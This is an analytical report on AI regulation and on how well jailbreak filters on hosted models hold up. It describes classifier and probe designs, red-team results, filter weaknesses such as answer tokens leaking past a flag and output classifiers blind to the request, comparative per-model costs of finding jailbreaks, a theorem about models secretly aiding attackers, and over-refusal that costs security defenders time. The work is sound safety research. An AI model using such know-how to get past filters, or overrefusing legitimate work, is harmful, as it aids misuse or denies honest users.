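METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

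The AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If a legislature started a similar law today and the trend continued, the number of doublings before the law took effect would be:

39 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 10.8

After 10.8 doublings, the time horizon would be roughly 1,800 times as long, growing from 27 hours to more than 20 years of full-time human work. For a law that took 12 months, like SB 53, the time horizon would double 3.3 times, or grow about tenfold.

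These figures apply to a law begun now, and they overstate the change that took place while the EU was writing its act. In January METR (2026) put the longer-run doubling time at about 196 days. At that rate the horizon doubled about six times between April 2021 and August 2024, a roughly 70-fold increase.

The projection is also very sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but making it 10% longer or shorter changes the projected growth over 39 months to about 900-fold or about 4,200-fold. The horizons were less certain than the doubling time, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

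Doublings of the time horizon are not equal steps, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) also cautions that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, and AI tends to fail at longer tasks in more complicated ways, which take people longer to fix.

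But even an exact projection wouldn't be enough to work out how many of a law's provisions would stop working, because that depends on what each provision refers to. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whether the intruder's model can work alone for an hour or a year. A duty to keep safeguards at the state of the art becomes more demanding as safeguards improve. A compute threshold, by contrast, becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, and a list of required tests can become useless as soon as models pass them all.

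The need for new rules doesn't closely follow the doublings in how long AI can work on software either. Nudification apps became a political problem because an existing ability became cheap and easy to use, and the EU could not have foreseen that by tracking those doublings.

A rule can also become too weak while it still applies. SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, which may be enough when an attack unfolds over weeks, but not when agents can take over thousands of computers in an afternoon. California could easily draft an amendment replacing the 15 days with New York's 72 hours, but the change would still need a bill, a vote and the governor's signature.

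The count is more useful for deciding how often to revisit the law. California's technology department will review the law's definitions once a year, and at the current pace the time horizon would grow about tenfold between reviews. The legislature would then need several more months to act on the department's advice. An agency that could change the threshold itself, as the European Commission can, would avoid most of that delay if it was willing to use the power.

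## How well filters on hosted models hold up

A company that hosts its own model can replace a filter without waiting for a legislature, but that speed is useful only if the filters stop determined attackers. Since 2025, companies, a government institute and independent testers have examined whether they do, mostly with requests about chemical, biological and other weapons. The best filters now take far more effort to get past than earlier ones did, but skilled testers who keep trying usually succeed. Some companies still leave out protections that their rivals use.

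### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that they were designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work reliably on nearly all questions. An untrained person who wants to make a chemical weapon has to complete many steps, needs detailed instructions for them, and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A trick that works on one question in ten is therefore of little use to him, but a universal jailbreak gives him, in effect, a model without safeguards.

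The written rules, or constitution, list both forbidden and permitted subjects in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting false positives, presumably because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would also flag harmless chemistry.

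A language model then turns the rules into examples. Because this model was trained to be helpful but never trained to refuse, it will write both harmful and harmless questions, with answers, for each subject on the lists. Another model removes any refusals. Software then makes the examples more varied by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless material from contractors to reduce false positives further.

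They used these examples to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request before the guarded model answers. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole answer before they see any text.

The output classifier therefore has to judge an answer from its beginning. After each token *t*, it estimates *p*(*t*), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. Training penalises an estimate more the further it is from the correct label, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. In use, the system stops the answer at the first token where *p*(*t*) exceeds the threshold, even in the middle of a sentence.

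This design makes it fairly easy to add a safeguard after release. If a new danger appears, the company can add it to the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the guarded model. But someone must first notice the danger and describe it, so a filter built from rules, like a statute, can lag behind misuse.

### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to attack an early version through HackerOne, a website where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Language models graded the answers against lists of the details a useful answer would contain. To succeed, a participant had to get answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded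 model gave.

Nobody succeeded in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of trying. The central estimate, based on usage logs and participants' own reports, was 4,720 hours. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no participant got more than six of the ten questions answered. Participants did extract some harmful information, but nobody bypassed the classifiers completely.

One participant seemed to have a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which could send the user up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it as harmful. A company that tests only its classifier would miss this kind of failure.

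The early version also refused far more requests than later ones, and a filter is much easier to make robust if it can turn away many honest users. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of the training data, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. That is a big improvement, but a fixed set of attacks is an easier test than a paid human who studies each refusal and tries something else. In 2025, the only version that had withstood human attackers was the early one, which wasn't practical.

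### What the 2026 version changed

A year later, Anthropic's researchers reported that the 2025 design could be beaten. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), red teamers attacked a version set to refuse few harmless requests. They found four jailbreaks that drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on each of the test's eight questions. Each jailbreak took an average of 27 hours' work.

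The main weakness was that the output classifier judged each answer without seeing the request. Some harmful answers look innocent to a reader who doesn't know the question. The researchers fixed this with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer against the request as the model writes.

Such attacks also make the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This gives some extra protection, because a novice who gets wrong instructions probably won't notice. But the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, since it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

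The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen every exchange. The smaller classifier flags about 10% of exchanges and passes them to the larger one, which makes the final decision. The smaller one can err toward flagging because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

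| System | Red teamers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Exchange classifiers with a small screen in front | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of the eight questions. The exchange classifier's rate of these vulnerabilities is about half that of the old design, but it rests on only two discoveries. If both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would do this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed may also be a sign of its robustness, since only one jailbreak got that much detail on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

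The researchers' other major change was to look inside the guarded model. As a language model works, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it reads or writes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on averages over several neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word wouldn't get a harmless answer flagged. Probes and separate classifiers seem to detect somewhat different things, so the two together work better than either alone.

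The final system screens every exchange with a probe, then uses a probe and a separate classifier together to decide the suspicious cases. It flags about one ordinary exchange in 2,000. Red teamers spent over 1,700 hours on it and found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than in any of the other systems. None of them got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. That is harder than getting half the detail, so the result doesn't rule out a jailbreak that gets slightly vaguer answers to all eight.

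The contests also missed jailbreaks that other attackers could find. Bounty hunters found no full-detail universal jailbreak for the version with a small screen and no probes, but experts outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product, and only for weapons of mass destruction. The tests are good evidence that a company can improve a filter within a year without refusing more honest requests, but weaker evidence of how well the filter would withstand a well-funded attacker.

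### Government testers broke every system

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with companies to test their safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Defenders therefore can't count on jailbreaks making a model less competent, though some do.

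The institute also found that some systems had become much harder to break. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using an already public weakness. The later one took over seven hours and required a new attack. The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and better refusal training at OpenAI.

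Seven hours is only one working day for a specialist, but the institute expects that a novice would need far longer, and these filters are mainly meant to stop novices. In ordinary use, a company can also notice a customer who spends a whole day on failed requests about pathogens, and close the account. The comparison covers only two systems, so it shows how much a company can improve in six months but gives little evidence of how much most companies did.

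Protection also varied by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports that jailbreaking took five hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Within a single subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Companies have worked hardest on biology, and the institute adds that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend.

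The institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge and how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The *R*² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a request that its classifier can't. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. The *R*² doesn't prove this, because it shows only that capability explains little of the variation, but the wide gaps between companies support the conclusion.

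These findings cover models released up to October 2025, and companies have replaced their leading models several times since. The institute also measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, but it warns that compliance may not indicate risk, since an answer can be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

### Comparing companies in 2026

Before 2026, companies mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a new model with its predecessor. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models in July for their *AI Security Leaderboard*. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that also tests models for developers before release.

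The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks and had experts assemble another 500. They tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area. They then estimated what it would cost an attacker with the same tools to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

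| Model | Developer | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The experts hadn't tailored their attacks to any one model, yet more than three-quarters were universal against Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues say that publicly described defences, already used by other companies, would have prevented these failures. They recommend independent filters for requests and answers, along with monitors that read the model's reasoning and internal signals, which is very similar to what Anthropic built. xAI and Google could presumably have afforded these safeguards.

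Newer models aren't always safer. The experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, so xAI appears to have strengthened its safeguards in that area. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. The previous Claude and GPT models had also withstood every attack.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its most weakly guarded model, because a criminal whom one model refuses can try another. This is mostly right, but it depends on what the weakly guarded model can do. If only the best-guarded model can find a particular flaw in the hospital's program, that model's filters still protect the hospital until another model catches up. The UK institute similarly says that strong defences on the most capable systems can preserve an adaptation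 buffer.

The announcement also overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of finding an attack that works reliably in at least one area, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biological weapons.

The two zeros in the table also need care. FAR.AI wrote all its attacks in advance and didn't adjust them in response to a model's answers, as Anthropic's red teamers and the institute's experts could. A random sample can also miss rare successes. If an attack fails every time in 1,000 random trials, statisticians can usually rule out a success rate above about 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, up to this many could still work:

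0.003 × 100,000,000 = 300,000

An attacker would have trouble finding one of them, which is why the estimated cost is so high. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, so a model that fails it has poor safeguards, but a more patient attacker may still get past the safeguards of a model that meets it.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, covers some successors to the models in FAR.AI's comparison. It measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, measured in November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

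These percentages look small, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 50 attempts at a 1.4% success rate, or after 11 at 6.2%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attack that has just failed will often fail again, while a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. One success also gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak would, because it may yield only one of the dozens of answers that a weapon requires. Gray Swan's rates are therefore useful for ranking models and tracking changes, but they can't show how close an attacker could get to a working weapon.

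Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In one that ended on 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The gap between companies' safeguards was evidently still wide at the end of 2026. Of the 4,508 red teamers in Gray Swan's competition figures, only 1,179 ever broke a model, so about three-quarters failed even among people who chose to enter such contests.

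A model that refused every request would get a perfect score from both FAR.AI and Gray Swan. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that tries to correct this by also giving models credit for answering harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold under common attacks.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

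A count of jailbreaks gives a trick that produces an insult the same weight as one that produces a working cyberattack. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale to distinguish them. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to use. Ferreira compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

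In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). It rates each jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily a criminal could discover it. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0, however well it works.

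Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can find the flaw. In the hospital example, an intruder gains little by tricking a model into finding a flaw that a free scanner would report. A jailbreak that reliably uncovers flaws no other model can find belongs near the top of the scale.

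An agreed scale would help a company and a government decide whether a jailbreak justifies taking a model offline or can wait for the next update. It can't measure how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, or how likely criminals are to find them. It also depends on judgements about what attackers can already do, and a company that grades its own model has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft sensibly lets reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it, though a lenient reviewer could still give low marks on the four questions that determine it.

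### Repairing filters after release

A company can't repair a filter until it hears about the jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that the channels for reporting jailbreaks are poor. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for doing so. Gleave, a co-author, leads FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of these companies. Even so, he and his co-authors write, companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to act.

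He has an interest in the matter, since his organisation's work is finding jailbreaks, but his complaint fits FAR.AI's results. A company that can fix a weakness in days may leave it open for months if nobody requires it to respond. A law could require companies to respond to serious reports by a deadline, which would address this without prescribing any particular filter. An outside body could settle disputes about severity.

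The fastest repair is usually to make a classifier more suspicious. When Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service in the summer of 2026, it explained that it had given the model's cyber classifiers a wider "safety margin" than earlier models had, so they block more borderline requests. The classifiers sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
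| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until the company can identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Often allow, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, repairing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

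The maintainer of the hospital's program can therefore get the model's help repairing a known flaw. The model may refuse to look for ordinary flaws, and it is designed to refuse to look for very subtle ones.

Filters' success against chemical weapons may therefore not carry over to cyberattacks, where the dual-use dilemma is harder to avoid. Filters also have to improve as models do. Anthropic's release pause in November happened because its classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models.

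### The theoretical limit on filters

Some computer scientists think that filters placed outside a model can never be fully reliable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a powerful model that nobody trusts, with a filter that reads each request and decides whether to pass it on. The filter must let ordinary requests through and use much less computing than the model. The second condition is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need safeguards.

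The proof borrows an idea from cryptography, the time-lock puzzle. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set amount of computation, and no shortcut exists. If the harmful meaning of a request emerges only after a long calculation, a model with enough computing power can reach it and a faster filter can't. In outline, if solving takes time *t*, the result applies when:

filter's time < *t* ≤ model's time

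Ball and colleagues show that a model can exist for which no filter this limited can do much better than guess at telling such harmful requests from innocent ones. A filter that blocks the harmful requests will also block innocent ones at about the same rate.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography, and that innocent requests are varied enough for harmful ones to be hidden among them. Most importantly, the researchers construct a special model for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They have shown that some possible models defeat every filter that uses little compute, but they have not shown that Claude or GPT does.

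The result extends to much more powerful filters if the model secretly cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that read the model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In this case, the model produces answers that look safe to any efficient filter but have harmful consequences. The researchers give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. To prove the theorem, though, they have to construct the standard of harm as well as the model.

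They defend such artificial examples by pointing out that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed theoretical until someone exploited them. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had looked contrived. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the combination companies actually use, in which training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, and filters with limited computing power check what remains.

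These results are a good reason to distrust any company that promises a perfect filter, but a filter can prevent a great deal of harm without catching everything. If an expert needs a day to break a system and most contestants never manage it, the filter is stopping many people who would otherwise get help. The theorem also concerns single requests, while a company can watch an account over weeks and close it.

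The main theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, which Anthropic's probes do have. A probe reads the activations after the model has done the long calculation that an outside filter doesn't have the computing power to do, so the proof doesn't apply to probes as it stands. Attackers may still find requests that the probes miss, but Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety can't come from external filters alone is a reason to build more safeguards of this kind. Companies that run their own models are best placed to build them, because a business that rents access to someone else's model usually sees only the requests and the answers.

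## What guardrails cost users and developers

Filters that stop criminals can also block honest users, and laws that prevent harm can also keep useful products off the market. Supporters of permissionless innovation think these losses are large and mostly invisible. Companies have published enough figures on filters to check part of this claim. The best filters now inconvenience few people, though they hinder some professions much more than others. The evidence on laws is harder to interpret, and the best of it comes from privacy law because most AI rules are new.

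### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The share of blocked requests that are truly harmful is:

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

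Suppose a company receives a billion requests, of which one in a million is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many requests are harmful.

Harmful requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

Harmless requests blocked: 999,999,000 × 0.0005 ≈ 500,000

Only about one in 527 of the blocked requests is harmful. Catching more harmful requests would hardly change this share, because a filter that caught all 1,000 of them would still block 500,000 harmless ones. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of roughly 500, to about one in a million.

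The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are:

| Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests blocked, per billion | Harmless requests blocked, per billion | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 950 | 500,000 | 0.19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 500,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95,000 | 500,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950,000 | 499,500 | 66% |

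A company could therefore make fewer mistakes per criminal caught by applying its filter only to subjects where misuse is more common, such as making pathogens more dangerous. The gain would be smaller in practice than in the table, because honest questions about pathogens are harder to distinguish from harmful ones than honest questions about cooking are, which would raise the false positive rate.

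Half a million mistakes is one request in 2,000. If the mistakes fell evenly, someone who sent 20 requests a day would run into about four a year. But they don't, so most people would probably never see one, while a virologist might see several a week.

Whether 526 mistaken blocks for each harmful request stopped is acceptable depends on the harm. It is acceptable if the filter stops people trying to make nerve agents and honest users lose a few minutes each, but it would be far too many for a filter against rude jokes.

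The calculation also limits what a company should do after its filter flags a request. If it closed an account after one flag, nearly everyone it punished would be innocent. Waiting for a second flag seems to help a great deal. If one user in a million is malicious, each user sends two requests, and the filter's errors are independent, the share of twice-flagged users who are malicious is:

*pr*² / (*pr*² + (1 − *p*)*f*²) ≈ 78%

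But the errors are not independent, because the virologist's second question is likely to resemble her first. A company that relied on repeated flags alone would end up closing scientists' accounts. It needs a person, or at least a more careful model, to review what the user was doing.

### What deployed classifiers cost

Anthropic has published figures for several versions of its classifiers, which are meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Sharma and colleagues reported that the practical 2025 version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, a large expense for a company that serves millions of people, most of whom will never need the safeguard.

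The later systems cost much less to run. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final version on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a "shadow deployment", meaning the system classified requests but took no action on the results.

| System | Share of real requests it would refuse | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 0.073% | 100 |
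| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Exchange classifiers with a small screen in front | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probes | 0.050% | 3.5 |

These refusal rates include any requests that really were harmful, so the false positive rates are slightly lower.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final system, compared with 0.38% for the previous year's. Most of that improvement didn't come from the new design, since their own version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when they tuned it to refuse few harmless requests. The new design's main advantages are that it is harder to break and far cheaper, at a similar refusal rate.

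The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old safeguard's cost, not of the model's. If the old safeguard still added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new one would add:

0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

This estimate is rough because the researchers changed the guarded model between systems. Still, it suggests that computing costs are no longer a good reason for a large company to leave out such classifiers. Most of the saving comes from the probe, which passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computing power.

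A small developer would find guardrails harder to afford than a large one would. Computing costs rise and fall with the number of customers, but writing the rules, training the classifiers and paying people to attack them costs much the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. A firm that builds on another company's hosted model avoids most of this work but inherits that company's false positives.

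The average also doesn't show which users are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe used alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. A rate of 0.05% across all of Claude's users could be much higher among chemists. That rate also covers only refusals related to weapons of mass destruction. Cyber classifiers screen requests from millions of programmers and probably block a larger share of honest users.

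### Scoring refusals and answers together

A company can improve either its false positive rate or its catch rate by letting the other get worse, so neither figure means much by itself. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines the two. It tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, then averages the percentage of harmful requests refused and the percentage of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to the first. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones therefore scores higher than one that refuses 80% and answers 95%.

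That weighting is a value judgment. Artificial Analysis justifies it by pointing to the harms covered, which it selected because nearly everyone condemns them and they have no legitimate use. A hospital's software team would probably prefer a different weighting, and someone buying a homework helper for children would probably prefer another. Both would likely find the two underlying percentages more useful than the combined score.

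One of the index's five parts adapts OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a set of toxic requests and a set of harmless ones that touch on sensitive subjects, both from a full collection of about 80,000. The lab's version counts refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases. That method takes little computing power, but it can miss a model that gives a vague, useless answer instead of openly refusing. Because the harmless set consists of questions that models tend to refuse wrongly, a model that refuses 5% of them might refuse hardly any ordinary requests, so the result can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%.

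The index tests hosted models through their developers' own services, including any filters, and tests open-weight models without a separate filter. This is a fair way to estimate what a criminal could get from each, but less fair as a guide for a business that plans to add its own filter to an open-weight model.

More importantly, Artificial Analysis started the index with easier cases, leaving out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement or depends heavily on context. It plans to add subtler harms later. False positives do most of their damage where context matters, so a model could score very well and still refuse to help the maintainer of the hospital's scheduling program look for flaws in it.

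### What defenders lose

People who defend computer networks complain that guardrails slow their work. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose when a hosted model refuses a legitimate task, such as unscrambling malware to see what it does or explaining how an exploit works. An analyst then has to do the work by hand, perhaps while an intruder is still inside the network. Bianco writes for Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products and has an interest in the subject.

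Bianco's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual hosted model, the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business, and that a hospital could not have done the same.

He writes that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them, or strip the refusals out of one that does. Defenders who stay with hosted models therefore face refusals that attackers avoid. He adds that hosted models were once worth using anyway because they were much better at reasoning, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap.

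One incident can't show how often refusals delay defenders, and Bianco gives no refusal rates. His argument is convincing for tasks that any model can do, such as explaining a well-known exploit, but much weaker for finding flaws that only the best hosted model can find, because criminals then have no equally good model to turn to.

He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback model that won't refuse. Both are sensible. Publishing the records would also provide the figures this debate lacks.

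The AI companies' alternative is trusted access. Customers who pass an identity check like the one Wybitul proposed can use abilities that the company blocks for everyone else. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 would allow this.

Vetting users can reduce the number of honest people a filter turns away. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to write an exploit, and ten of them are criminals. A filter that blocks all 1,000 turns away 99 honest people for each criminal. If 900 of the honest people have passed an identity check, the company can answer them and block only the remaining 100, who include all ten criminals. It then turns away nine honest people for each criminal.

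The 90 honest people who remain are likely to be the hardest to vet, such as volunteers, students and staff of small organisations. A criminal can also steal a trusted customer's password, so the company still has to monitor trusted accounts. Vetting also has to happen before an emergency, because a hospital that first applies the morning after an intrusion is no better off than one without access.

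Even a trusted access scheme that worked well would probably not satisfy Bianco. He wants "operational sovereignty", by which he means that defenders, not the model's developer, decide what their AI may do. Trusted access leaves that decision with the developer, who could tighten the rules overnight.

### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The best-known evidence that a digital law reduced innovation concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They report that the law drove out over a third of the available apps and that the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

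Their explanation rests on a simple model of a developer's decision. Before the law, a developer launches an app if the revenue she expects, *r*, is greater than the cost of developing it, *C*<sub>0</sub>. The law raises the cost to *C*<sub>1</sub>, because she has to pay for legal advice and give users access to their data. It also lowers her revenue by Δ, because she can't use personal data as freely for advertising. She now launches only if:

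*r* − Δ > *C*<sub>1</sub>

A developer who expects an app to cost €9,000 and earn €10,000 would launch it. If a law adds €800 to the cost and takes €500 from the revenue, she expects to spend €9,800 and earn €9,500, so she gives up the idea. The owner of an existing app has already paid to develop it and knows what it earns, so he removes it only if the remaining revenue doesn't justify the cost of making it comply.

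Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so the law removes popular apps as well as marginal ones. Suppose one new app in 100 becomes popular and nobody can tell which. If launches fall from 10,000 to 5,280, users lose about 47 popular apps along with thousands of unpopular ones. Janßen and colleagues found something close to this. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year or so of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches. They estimate that in the long run the law reduces the value users get from apps by 32%, without counting any benefit from better privacy.

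Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute the cause, arguing that Google was clearing out its store at the same time. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that handled sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, about eight weeks before the law took effect. Google more likely caused that drop, since it could easily delete that many apps at once and thousands of developers were unlikely to quit on the same day.

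The paper also compares Google's store with Apple's, which had to obey the same law. Apple's store lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, continuing a decline that had begun earlier. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Apple charges developers $99 a year while Google charges $25 once, so Apple's store probably had fewer neglected apps that a new cost could push out.

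The Oxford criticism makes one-third a very doubtful estimate of the law's effect. Google's stricter reviews and its changes to search may also explain part of the fall in new apps. But the law did have some effect. In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the losses.

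### Investors after the same law

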